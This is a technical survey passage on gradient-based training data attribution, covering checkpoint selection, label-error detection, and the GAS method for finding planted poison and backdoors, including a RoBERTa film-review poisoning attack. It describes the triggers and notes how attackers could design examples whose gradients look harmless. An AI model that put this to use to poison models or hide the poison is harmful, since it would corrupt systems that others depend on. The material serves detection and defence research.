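Gradients also shrink in classifiers and language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual loss, −log *p*, with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the gradient of the usual loss is only 1 − *p* times as long. If the log-odds gradient stays the same length while *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the gradient of the usual loss becomes 500 times shorter.

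This shortening affects both gradients in the dot product. A short training gradient lowers that example's rank at the checkpoint. A short test gradient shrinks every example's score by the same factor, so the checkpoint's ranking stays the same but counts for less in the sum. In the worked example, the test gradient is about 17 times longer at the first checkpoint than at the second. GAS divides by the lengths of both gradients, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this keeps any single checkpoint from dominating the score.

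More checkpoints don't always make up for fading gradients. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. TracIn, which used several checkpoints, and Grad-Dot, which used one, both recovered less than 35 per cent of the documents in every configuration. In one configuration, computing Grad-Dot's gradients from the log-odds raised its recall from 1 to 35 per cent without extra checkpoints. For these models, correcting the length of the gradients helped more than using more checkpoints.

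### How well checkpoints match the full training run

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much accuracy TracInCP loses by using checkpoints in place of individual steps. For 100 MNIST test images, they computed the correlation between TracInCP scores and scores from the step-by-step formula. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint. Using more checkpoints improved the match further, and choosing them from periods when the loss was falling fast worked better than spacing the same number evenly.

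Part of this result follows from how the step-by-step score is calculated. Steps with large gradients contribute the most to it, so the score at a checkpoint from a period of large gradients will resemble the total. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen checkpoints can approximate the score from thousands of steps in a small network, but not that the step-by-step score identifies the examples responsible for a prediction.

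*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar check for a related score. The researchers reran a language model's training over three intervals between checkpoints and saved the parameters at every step. They sampled 100 training examples per step and compared each example's exact contribution with the estimate from the checkpoints. The correlation was positive in all three intervals but much weaker early in training, because the parameters move further between checkpoints then.

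Early training contributes much of the score, but it is also when a saved checkpoint is the poorest substitute for the steps around it. Saving checkpoints more often during this period would address the problem.

Related work on label errors suggests that detection worsens only gradually with fewer checkpoints. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for annotation errors in videos using each example's loss at every checkpoint, without gradients. On surgical videos with wrong labels, the AUC fell from 92.0 per cent with all checkpoints to 89.1 with every second one and 85.7 with every tenth. Using fewer checkpoints hurt detection more for errors in the timing of events, because these affected the loss at only some checkpoints.

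### Examples that matter at different times

A model may learn some kinds of examples earlier than others. Pruthi and colleagues studied this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed the labels of a tenth of the training pictures and ranked all the pictures by self-influence, the score of a training example on its own loss. The mislabelled pictures in the top tenth of the ranking included a larger share of deer and frogs when the scores came from the epoch 30 checkpoint, and more trucks when they came from epoch 150. The mix was different again at epoch 270. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the model learns to recognise the classes at different times, though they did not test that explanation. The changing mix shows that the checkpoints contain different information, but measuring how much combining them helps would require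 comparing detection rates.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared how well GAS finds planted training examples when it uses several checkpoints, only the initial parameters, or only the final ones. Since GAS normalises the gradients, fading cannot account for much of the difference. They tested three attacks. The first was a backdoor that made a model classify cars as dogs when the picture contained a trigger (one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint pattern). The other two poisoned a film-review classifier and an image classifier. The table shows the AUPRC for finding the planted examples, averaged over the cases tested for each attack.

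| Attack | Initial parameters only | Final parameters only | Several checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoor (three triggers) | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Text poisoning (four reviews) | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Image poisoning (three class pairs) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Using several checkpoints gave the highest average in each of the ten cases. The gain over using only the final parameters was small where these already worked well, such as the backdoor with the faint pattern (1.00 against 0.999), and large for image poisoning. In the hardest case, a deer misclassified as a frog, the AUPRC rose from 0.60 with the final parameters to 0.89 with several checkpoints.

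Which of the two single checkpoints worked better also depended on the attack. The initial parameters were almost useless for the backdoor, where they were random, but worked better than the final ones for image poisoning, where they were pretrained. Pretraining alone does not explain this, because the final parameters worked much better for the text classifier, which also started from pretrained parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that planted examples can differ in content and so align with the target at different points in training.

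They conclude that combining checkpoints may often beat the best single checkpoint. The experiment supports this only for the first and last checkpoints. It did not test any from the middle of training, which worked better than the last on MNIST. It also shows that an investigator who must choose one checkpoint without knowing the attack may choose badly.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also give a security argument for looking at the whole training run. An attacker who simulates training could design planted examples whose gradients look harmless at the end. But for the attack to work, those examples must push the model towards the target at some point. Checkpoints from throughout training therefore make the attack harder to hide, as long as one of them falls near that point.

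### The luck of batch order

In one experiment by Hammoudeh and Lowd, TracInCP was better than TracIn at finding planted data, even though TracIn is closer to what happened in training. They trained a classifier to tell frogs from airplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. During the third epoch, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. TracIn therefore gave far more credit to a zero that was in a minibatch when the loss was high than to a nearly identical zero that came up later. TracInCP avoids this by comparing all the zeros at the same checkpoints.

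Hammoudeh and Lowd describe comparing gradients across checkpoints as simulating an example's average influence over different batch orders. This is suited to finding planted examples, because an attacker who cannot predict the batch order has to design examples that work on average.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison is limited because they computed TracIn at only a small, evenly spaced subset of steps and treated the minibatches in between as part of a single update, so they compared two approximations. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues used every step and got the opposite result, with step-by-step TracIn finding mislabelled digits slightly faster than TracInCP did with every 30th checkpoint. TracInCP's advantage may depend on how strongly the loss fluctuates within an epoch, though neither experiment tested this.

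Scoring every example at each checkpoint doesn't remove all the randomness, since a different training order would have led to different parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest averaging the scores over several trained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this with TracInCP. It combines five checkpoints from each of 20 training runs for a question-answering task, and six checkpoints from each of ten runs for a language-modelling task. This requires 100 and 60 passes over the training data, respectively, far more than most investigators could run for a large model.

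### Cases where more checkpoints add little

Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, found no benefit from additional checkpoints in a different task, choosing a small subset of a dataset so that a model trained on it is similar to one trained on the full dataset. Their algorithm swaps examples in and out to reduce the difference between the subset's average gradient and the full dataset's, summed over the checkpoints. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 20 checkpoints, retrained a classifier on each subset, and measured its accuracy on test images.

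| Checkpoints | Accuracy with 10% of the data | With 20% | With 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 80.1% | 87.1% |
| 15 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 69.9% | 80.3% | 87.0% |

The differences are about as large as chance would produce, and there is no trend. Inane and colleagues therefore used a single checkpoint for their other experiments. That checkpoint came from the end of the first epoch, so the result is not evidence for or against using only the final one.

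Selection also tolerates more error than attribution does. A selected set contains thousands of pictures, so errors in individual gradients can cancel out in its average. Such errors matter when an investigator looking for the source of one output needs the right few examples at the top of a list. The best training set must also avoid redundancy, but Inane and colleagues point out that ranking examples by the dot product with the average gradient, as a TracIn-style selection method would, ignores how similar the chosen examples are to each other. An investigator tracing a poisoning attack, however, wants to find all the near-duplicates.

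The accuracy measure was probably not very sensitive either. The algorithm could make at most 200 swaps, so with the same starting set, the choice of checkpoints could affect only a few hundred of several thousand pictures. Random selection is also a strong baseline in this kind of test, which leaves little room for better gradients to raise accuracy.

Results for TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, bear more directly on attribution. TRAK approximates a trained network with a linear classifier that takes projected gradients as its inputs, and averages over many trained models to reduce noise. A common test for such methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and take the rank correlation between the models' outputs and the outputs that the attribution scores predict. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with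 the final checkpoints of 100 separate runs. It reached 0.350 with 100 late checkpoints from ten runs, and 0.329 with 100 from five runs. Taking several checkpoints from each run therefore reduced the number of training runs from 100 to five and lowered the score by about 7 per cent.

TRAK uses these checkpoints differently from TracIn. It estimates how the finished model would respond to different training data, and its late checkpoints serve as slightly different versions of that model. Early checkpoints were less useful. With 100 separate runs and smaller sketches, the LDS was 0.100 when training stopped after one epoch, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. TracIn's sum needs gradients from before the model learned an example, so the best checkpoints for one method may be poor choices for the other. However, Pruthi and colleagues mention a similar averaging effect as one possible reason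 for TracIn's performance, since machine translation engineers already combine checkpoints to get better predictions.

In the same experiments, averaging TracIn's scores over separate runs improved their agreement with retraining, but adding more epochs from each run made little difference. This is more direct evidence against the value of extra checkpoints than the selection results are, at least when the aim is to predict the effect of retraining. Similarly, in Nautival's paired run with Traceprop, gradients from the whole run did no better than final ones.

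### Scores from the final checkpoint alone

Many studies that report TracIn results use only one checkpoint, usually the last. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computes TracInCP only at the end of training. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does the same to reduce computation. With one checkpoint, the learning rate multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking is the same as Grad-Dot's.

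A score from only the final checkpoint can be very different from the original method's score. When Pruthi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first three of their nine checkpoints and had fallen to 0.0001 by the last. TracInCP weights each checkpoint by its learning rate, so the first three receive 90 per cent of the total weight and the last receives the least, 0.03 per cent. Poor results in studies that score only the final checkpoint are therefore evidence against final-checkpoint dot products, but they don't show how TracInCP would have done with earlier checkpoints.

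*MathaMAGICal* (2026) found a large gap between using a single checkpoint and using a method that follows training. In a model with 152 million parameters, dot products at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero, while MAGIC, which differentiates through the training steps, scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps each. This doesn't show that adding checkpoints would close the gap, because MAGIC also captures how a step on one example changes later steps, which TracIn leaves out however many checkpoints it uses. Over a full training run of a smaller model, MAGIC's LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Its rankings of individual blocks of data also didn't carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, where the rank correlation was at most 0.09. If TracIn's rankings carry over just as poorly, checkpoints from someone else's run on the same data would be of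 little use for explaining an output.

### Choosing checkpoints and paying for them

The evidence favours checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with closer spacing where it falls faster. Pruthi and colleagues recommend this over even spacing because gradients become tiny once the loss flattens. They still spaced their checkpoints evenly in several applications, using six for a text classifier and three for ImageNet (epochs 30, 60 and 90). Hammoudeh and Lowd also used even spacing and chose the number of checkpoints based on the available compute.

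*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) automates the choice of checkpoints. Its system, FG-Trac, monitors the loss on held-out data and picks three checkpoints after large drops, which avoids the noisy gradients at the start of training and the flat stretch at the end. But average loss can be a poor guide to a particular attack, because a model may learn a few planted examples abruptly while the loss on everything else hardly changes. Adding a checkpoint or two from outside the steepest periods is therefore a sensible precaution.

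The image-poisoning results show that the initial parameters are worth including when training starts from a pretrained model. If a network is trained from scratch, its initial parameters are random, and the backdoor results suggest leaving them out.

The weight given to each checkpoint seems to matter less than when in training it was saved. Pruthi and colleagues' search for label errors worked about as well with equal weights, even though these raise the last checkpoint's share of the total weight from 0.03 to 11 per cent. This is probably because the model ended up fitting 99.6 per cent of the training labels, including the wrong ones, so its late gradients were too small to affect the sum much. Normalising gives all gradients the same length, so the choice of weights could then have a larger effect.

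Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer resources than scoring with it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a copy of the parameters takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If training uses Adam, the investigator may also need the optimiser's two running averages for each parameter, which bring the total to 96 gigabytes. *GRASP* (2026) had to use a simplified version of one method in its comparison because the saved pretraining checkpoints lacked these averages, and the Adam-adjusted gradients that the full method needed could not be reconstructed without them.

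Scoring the full training set takes about one epoch of compute per checkpoint. For a language model trained on its data once, an investigator can save many checkpoints and first score a small sample of the data at all of them, to find where the rankings change and which few checkpoints are worth a full pass.

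## Tests with planted label errors and class checks

Researchers often test TracIn and similar methods by using them to find label errors. They change the labels of some training examples, train a model on the altered data, and rank the examples by self-influence, which is the score an example gets when it is compared with itself. In TracInCP, this score is the sum of the squared lengths of the example's gradients at the checkpoints, each weighted by that checkpoint's learning rate.

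### Why wrong labels raise self-influence

A wrongly labelled example tends to keep a large gradient because similar, correctly labelled examples pull the model the other way. Suppose a model has one parameter *w*, which is also its output, and the loss is ½(*w* − *y*)². Ten training examples have the label 1, and an eleventh with the same input has the wrong label −1. The average loss is lowest at *w* = 9/11, or about 0.82. The gradient there is −0.18 for each correct example and 1.82 for the wrong one, so the wrong one has 100 times the self-influence.

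The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the effect by how many similar examples the training data contains. A typical example has many, and training on them reduces its loss, so including the example itself makes little difference. A mislabelled example is "one of its kind", so only training on that example lowers its loss.

### The 2020 experiments

To make the planted errors realistic, Pruthi and colleagues first trained a model on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. For 10 per cent of the 50,000 training pictures, they changed the label to the wrong class that this model scored highest. They trained a ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, on the altered data and computed TracInCP from its last-layer gradients. They compared TracInCP with influence functions, also restricted to the last layer, and with representer points, a method that writes a model's last-layer output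 as a weighted sum over the training examples.

TracInCP placed more than 80 per cent of the errors in the first 20 per cent of its ranking, while the other two methods placed less than 50 per cent there. Someone who inspected the first 10,000 pictures would therefore find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors with TracInCP, fewer than 2,500 with either of the other methods, and about 1,000 with a random order.

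The wrong labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4 to 87.0 per cent. When Pruthi and colleagues corrected the errors found in a given share of each ranking, accuracy rose more with TracInCP's ranking than with the other two.

Part of TracInCP's advantage may come from using earlier checkpoints. Influence functions and representer points used only the model from the end of training, when it had learned nearly all of the wrong labels and most of the mislabeled examples no longer had unusually high loss.

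On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters, and TracIn again found more errors than both alternatives. A later test suggests that TracIn's lead over influence functions is smaller. *f-INE* (2025) tests a new method that accounts for randomness in training, using MNIST with 20 per cent of the labels changed at random. The method outperformed TracIn by only 0.05 per cent, and on average it outperformed influence functions by 3.83 per cent and TRAK by 13.85 per cent.

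### Ranking by loss instead

In the one-parameter example, the squared gradient is twice the loss, so self-influence and loss give the same ranking. The two are also closely related in the last layer of a classifier. Ignoring bias terms, the rank-one shortcut shows that the squared length of the last-layer gradient is the squared length of the layer's input times the squared length of the prediction error. The prediction error is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class.

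With two classes, the squared error is 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives the label. It rises with the loss, from 0.02 when *p* is 0.9 to 1.62 when *p* is 0.1. At a single checkpoint, the self-influence ranking can therefore differ from the loss ranking only because the layer's inputs differ in length. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes a score called EL2N, which uses only the length of the prediction error and is also generally higher for wrong labels.

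Ranking examples by loss needs no gradients, so self-influence is worth computing to find label errors only if it finds more of them. The fairest baseline would add up each example's loss over the same checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues did not compare TracIn with a loss ranking. They present the search for label errors as a way to evaluate influence methods and note that there may be other ways to find them.

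*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than the size of the loss, but this does not guarantee a higher detection rate. *Influence Sketching* (2016) tested a similar comparison on large regression models, using a different influence score. The researchers obtained judgments of how far a sample of labels could be trusted. Influence scores separated distrusted labels from trusted ones more clearly than squared residuals, which measure how badly the model fits each example. This may be because influence in a regression also depends on how unusual an example's features are.

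George and colleagues benchmark TracIn, a loss ranking and several other methods on 19 text and tabular datasets. One method, area under the margin, adds up over training how far the given label's score is above or below the highest score for any other label. Like TracIn, it uses the whole training run, but it doesn't need gradients. George and colleagues caution that their benchmark does not rank the methods definitively, because they could not tune every method fully. The surgical-video results in *Loss Knows Best* also show that losses recorded across checkpoints can find many errors without gradients. The evidence that TracIn's gradients improve on such a record is therefore still weak.

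In some tests, self-influence did no better than chance. Deng and colleagues found that most methods beat chance on MNIST, some with an AUC close to 1. But with a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, only TRAK had an AUC above 0.5. TRAK multiplies each training example's score by one minus the probability of its label, averaged over several models, so its success may come partly from directly measuring how badly the models predict the label. Ranking the examples by loss alone could have tested this, but Deng and colleagues did not include that comparison.

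*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar failure of TracIn and influence functions on a subset of CIFAR-10, and attributes it to mislabelled examples having smaller gradients than clean ones. This could happen if a network memorised the wrong labels while it was still unsure about some difficult clean images. The paper's proposed method measures how much an example's loss changes when the model trains further on that example. The change should be small for a clean example, since the model has already learned its label from similar examples.

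### Errors, rare examples and influence on others

George and colleagues warn that randomly planted label errors are easier to handle than real ones, which tend to be concentrated in particular regions of the data. They add that most detection methods also flag rare but correct examples, especially from small classes, and that removing these examples can make a model worse on the cases it has seen least.

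*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows this mixture in ImageNet. The pictures it displays from the top tenth by self-influence are either mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds and several objects. In the bottom tenth, the labelled object usually fills most of the picture. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an example, but it isn't enough to justify deleting it.

Self-influence never compares two different examples, which is the larger limitation for tracing an output to its source. A method could measure the length of every gradient correctly and still fail to find the training examples behind a prediction. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* brings in other examples by dividing each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples. Using the top ten worked best for a ResNet-18, and using the top 100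 worked best for a vision transformer.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) adds up each training example's influence on all the test inputs that the model misclassifies. On MNIST, most examples with flipped labels scored as highly harmful, while most of the others reduced the loss on these inputs. The separation was weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where many correctly labelled images also appeared harmful. Unlike a self-influence ranking, the approach needs test inputs with reliable labels.

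Self-influence cannot be used to test normalised gradients. Deng and colleagues note that an example's cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so every example ties and the ranking is no better than chance. A low result for Grad-Cos on this test is therefore not evidence against GAS. Cosine similarity can still help find label errors if it compares different examples. George and colleagues describe a method that compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of a minibatch that excludes it, and treats a low or negative cosine as a warning sign.

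### Checking the class of the top-ranked example

Class checks test the ranking of training examples for a separate test input, so they also work for cosine similarity. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two such checks. One, the identical class test, checks whether the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted for the test input. If a model classifies a picture as a cat, a picture of a dog is a poor explanation.

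For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided a dataset's classes into two groups, A and B, and trained a model to predict only the group. If the model correctly assigns a picture of a frog to group A, the top-ranked training example should also be a frog, not just any member of A. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, a random method would pass each with a probability of one divided by the number of classes.

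Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs and computed all scores from the finished model. The table shows the average pass rates. The rates for hidden layers cover only the neural networks, since logistic regression has none.

| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
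|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Grad-Cos | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity of all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | 66.9% | 62.1% |

Grad-Cos gets a near-perfect result on the class test partly because the gradient depends on the label. Hanawa and colleagues show that in logistic regression, the cosine similarity of two gradients equals the cosine similarity of the prediction errors times that of the inputs. If a model gives three classes equal probability, the prediction error is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an example of the first class and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for one of the second. The cosine similarity of the errors is then 1 for two examples of the same class and −0.5 for two of different classes. Prediction errors alone did about as well as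 chance on the subclass test, so Grad-Cos's success there depends on other information in the gradient.

The subclass results also vary widely. With MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study, Grad-Cos passed 54 per cent of the subclass tests on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 per cent for Grad-Dot and 71 per cent for the cosine similarity of all hidden layers. Grad-Cos passed only 6 per cent of the time in a stricter version that required all ten top-ranked examples to share the test input's subclass. An investigator who looked at all ten would therefore usually find pictures from other subclasses.

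### Outliers that appear for unrelated inputs

A dot product grows with the length of the gradients, so a training example with a very long gradient can outrank a better match. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A closely related training example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. An unrelated example with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.02 scores 1.0 and ranks higher.

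Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Few training images had extremely large gradients, but Grad-Dot and influence functions selected only those images, often the same ones for test images of different classes. Cosine similarity removed the effect. In a news classifier, for a test headline about a poll that showed Kerry widening his lead in California, Grad-Cos selected a headline about another Bush-Kerry poll, while Grad-Dot selected one about an adjourned trial.

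Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn. In their text classifier, training examples that the model misclassified had long gradients and were strong proponents or opponents of many test inputs. They removed these examples from the lists to make the pattern clearer. The top opponents of an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña were then entries labelled "Artist", two of them about people who were also politicians. However, this filter could also remove a mislabelled example that caused the error under investigation.

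The large gradient that ranks a mislabelled example high in self-influence can also put it on the lists of influential examples for inputs it has little to do with. Normalising the gradients avoids this and helps offset the low influence scores that confidently learned examples get because their loss is small.

### What a passed class check leaves open

A training example can share the test input's class without having affected the prediction. On MNIST, the cosine similarity of raw pixels passed 94 per cent of the class tests and 95 per cent of the subclass tests for the inputs used with a convolutional network, while Grad-Dot passed 30 and 42 per cent. The pixel comparison doesn't use the model, so its results would be the same for an untrained network.

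Hanawa and colleagues therefore added a third test, which compares the rankings from a trained model and a randomly initialised one. Similarity between raw inputs fails because the two rankings are identical. The cosine similarity of all hidden layers also fails, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on MNIST, while the correlation for Grad-Cos is close to zero. A low correlation shows that a score depends on the model's parameters, but it doesn't show that removing the top-ranked examples would change the prediction.

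Hanawa and colleagues describe all three tests as minimal requirements. They designed the class checks to measure whether an explanation is plausible to users, but an influential example may look implausible. The subclass test also excludes misclassified inputs, which are often the ones an investigator needs to explain.

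## Finding planted poison in classifiers

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tested whether attribution scores can find planted examples in a case they designed to be unrealistically easy. The training data for the frog-and-airplane classifier included 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" among 10,000 clean pictures. They chose these two classes because a classifier trained only on the clean pictures misclassified 47.5 per cent of the handwritten digits, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The classifier trained with the planted zeros labelled every zero in the test data "airplane", so the planted zeros were overwhelmingly responsible for that prediction.

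Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks. For each network, they used TracIn, TracInCP, influence functions and representer points to score the training images for one random test image of a handwritten zero. None of the four methods consistently ranked handwritten zeros among the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs first, although frogs have the opposite label. TracInCP did best. Influence functions and representer points, which use only the final model, did worst, in some cases by a factor of about ten.

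### The low-loss penalty

The chain rule explains most of this failure. An example's gradient is the product of how fast the loss changes with the model's output and how fast that output changes with the parameters. The first factor depends on how well the model already predicts the example's label. With two classes and a single output, its size is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the label. This factor also makes gradients shrink during training.

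Suppose the model gives a clean picture's label a probability of 0.7 and a planted zero's label a probability of 0.9999. The first factor is then 0.3 for the clean picture and 0.0001 for the zero. If the second factors have the same length, the clean picture's gradient is 3,000 times as long, so the clean picture outranks the zero even if its gradient is only a thousandth as well aligned with the test gradient. Scores built on unnormalised gradients therefore give little weight to examples the model has learned confidently, an effect Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty.

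For models with one output, they prove that a lower loss always means a smaller first factor, under conditions that the logistic and squared losses both meet. With more classes, a lower loss can come with a larger factor. If a model gives the label a probability of 0.5 and one other class the remaining 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the prediction error has length 0.71. If it gives the label 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, the loss rises to 0.80, but the length of the error falls to 0.58.

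Poisoned examples are especially prone to the penalty because they reduce each other's loss. The planted zeros look alike and share a label, so a training step on one lowers the loss on the others. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the clean pictures, both during training and at the end. Hammoudeh and Lowd also cite research that found networks are just as confident on poisoned examples from more advanced attacks, because networks quickly learn simple features that predict the label. A group of planted examples can therefore control a prediction even though each one appears to have almost no influence on it.

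A long gradient is a useful sign of isolated label errors, but not of groups of planted examples. In a speech-recognition attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd studied, some clean recordings had much longer gradients than any of the planted ones, so an investigator searching by self-influence would have checked those clean recordings first.

Saving checkpoints from before the model learned the poison reduces the problem, which helps explain TracInCP's lead. However, TracInCP still sums unnormalised dot products, so it penalises the planted examples at every checkpoint where their loss is low.

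### Normalising the gradients

GAS removes the penalty by dividing every gradient by its length, which turns each dot product into a cosine similarity:

GAS(*z*, *z*′) = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*), ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*′)), over the checkpoints *i* = 1 to *k*.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for TracInCP, so GAS uses the same checkpoints and takes about as long to compute.

In the two-parameter model with the clean example A and the poisoned example P, the test gradient is parallel to (0.2, 1), A's gradient lies along the first parameter's axis, and P's lies along the second's. The length of (0.2, 1) is about 1.02, so the cosine similarity with the test gradient is 0.2/1.02 = 0.196 for A and 1/1.02 = 0.981 for P. Training shortened the three gradients without changing their directions, so these values are the same at the start and end of training. Cosine similarity therefore ranks P first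 at both checkpoints, by a factor of five, whereas the plain dot product ranked A first at the late one.

On the test with handwritten zeros, normalising improved all four scores and raised the AUPRC by a factor of up to 25. After normalising, the five highest-ranked pictures were consistently zeros. GAS outperformed the normalised versions of the other three methods by a wide margin.

Dividing by the full length of the gradient corrects for the loss, but it also removes differences in the length of the second factor. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore tried dividing only by the size of the first factor. This version did even better than GAS on the handwritten zeros, with an AUPRC of 0.998, and about as well on two backdoor attacks. GAS did better on a text attack against a much larger model, where they think the second factor varies more. The good results from correcting only the first factor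 support their explanation that low loss was the main problem.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite had earlier proposed a similar correction for influence functions, but theirs requires multiplying each training gradient by the inverse Hessian. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this can take several hours for a single example, and the method's developers tested it only on training sets of a few hundred examples.

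The test gradient also needs normalising. It tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still random, and at checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from its final one. Dividing the gradient by its length gives more weight to checkpoints where the model already makes the suspicious prediction confidently.

Normalisation also means that GAS scores, unlike TracIn's idealised scores, do not add up to the total fall in test loss. An example can receive the highest possible cosine at a checkpoint where its gradient is so short that a step on it would hardly change the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that examples with long gradients have a large effect on the model, but they object that existing scores depend so heavily on gradient length that they favour examples that affect many predictions over those that mainly affect the target. GAS is therefore better suited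 to finding a group of responsible examples than to measuring how much each one contributed.

### Normalising layer by layer

A few layers can dominate the cosine similarity between two full gradients. In a backdoored image classifier, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers held 0.04 per cent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient, so on average each of their parameters contributed over 2,000 times as much as a parameter elsewhere. The first layer contributed more with some triggers, and the last layer with others.

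The layerwise version, GAS-L, splits each gradient by layer and normalises each part separately. Suppose a network has two layers with two parameters each, and consider these gradients at one checkpoint:

| | First layer | Second layer | Cosine with test, whole gradient | Sum of the two layers' cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test input | (6, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | | |
| Planted example | (0, 6) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.007 | 1.00 |
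| Clean example | (1, 6) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The planted example matches the test input exactly in the second layer, but that layer contributes so little to the gradient that GAS ranks the clean example first. GAS-L gives the layers equal weight and ranks the planted example first. Equal weighting also makes it easier for a chance match in an unimportant layer to affect the ranking, so GAS-L isn't always better.

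### Results on four published attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested the scores on four attacks that other researchers had developed. The speech backdoor adds a short burst of white noise to the start of a spoken-digit recording, which makes the model classify it as the next digit up. The image backdoor uses the one-pixel, four-pixel and faint-pattern triggers to make a model classify cars as dogs or airplanes as birds.

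The other two attacks are poisoning attacks that leave the target unaltered. The text attack is on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. It makes the model misclassify one short review. The planted texts are often garbled. For example, one that targets the review "a delightful coming-of-age story" reads "a wonderful comesowdergo-age tale". The image attack is a clean-label attack that targets a single picture.

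For each attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked a target at random and ranked all the training data by influence on that target. The table shows the AUPRC for finding the planted examples, averaged over all the digits, triggers, reviews or class pairs tested.

| Attack | Planted | Clean | Influence functions | TracInCP | GAS | GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
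| Image backdoor | 150 | 9,850 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Text poisoning | 50 | 67,349 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image poisoning | 50 | 24,950 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GAS and TracInCP use the same checkpoints, so the differences between their results come from normalisation. The largest difference was on text, where TracInCP's AUPRC ranged from 0.009 to 0.63 across the eight reviews, while GAS's was always at least 0.98. Normalising also improved the scores that use only the final model, usually about tenfold.

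Some results were weaker than the averages. For the image backdoor, GAS averaged 0.99 when the targets were cars but 0.84 when they were airplanes. The hardest case was the one-pixel trigger on airplanes, where GAS scored 0.74 and GAS-L 0.81. An investigator would still find most of the planted pictures near the top of the list, though mixed with clean ones.

On the image-poisoning attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested Deep k-NN, an existing defence against clean-label poisoning. It looks for training examples whose nearest neighbours, measured by the network's internal features, mostly have a different label. Its AUPRC averaged only 0.09. The comparison favours GAS in one respect, because GAS was given the target, while Deep k-NN searches the training data without one.

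### Finding the target

Attackers try to leave the model's accuracy on other inputs unchanged, so a defender may not know that an attack has happened, let alone which input it targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd developed FIT (framework for identifying targets) for this situation. It doesn't require data known to be clean or knowledge of the type of attack, but the defender has to choose which inputs to analyse.

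For each of these inputs, FIT computes a GAS score for every training example. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few very strong ones, and the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. If the input is a target, the planted examples should form a separate cluster with higher scores than the rest.

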